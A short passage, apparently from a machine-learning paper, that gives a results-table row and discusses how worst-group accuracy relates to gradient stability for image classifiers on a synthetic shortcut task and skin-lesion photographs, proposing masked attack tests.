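| New penalty, upper bound | 78.1% | 1.3 | 71.5% | 0.90 |

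With the synthetic shortcut, the networks with higher worst-group accuracy also had more stable gradients. On the skin photographs, however, the network with the best worst-group accuracy had less stable gradients than the ordinary one. The calculation gives only loose upper limits, so the real gradients may vary less than these figures suggest. Attacking each network twice, with changes allowed only outside the mask and then only inside it, would show whether the remedy removed the vulnerability or left it in the lesion.
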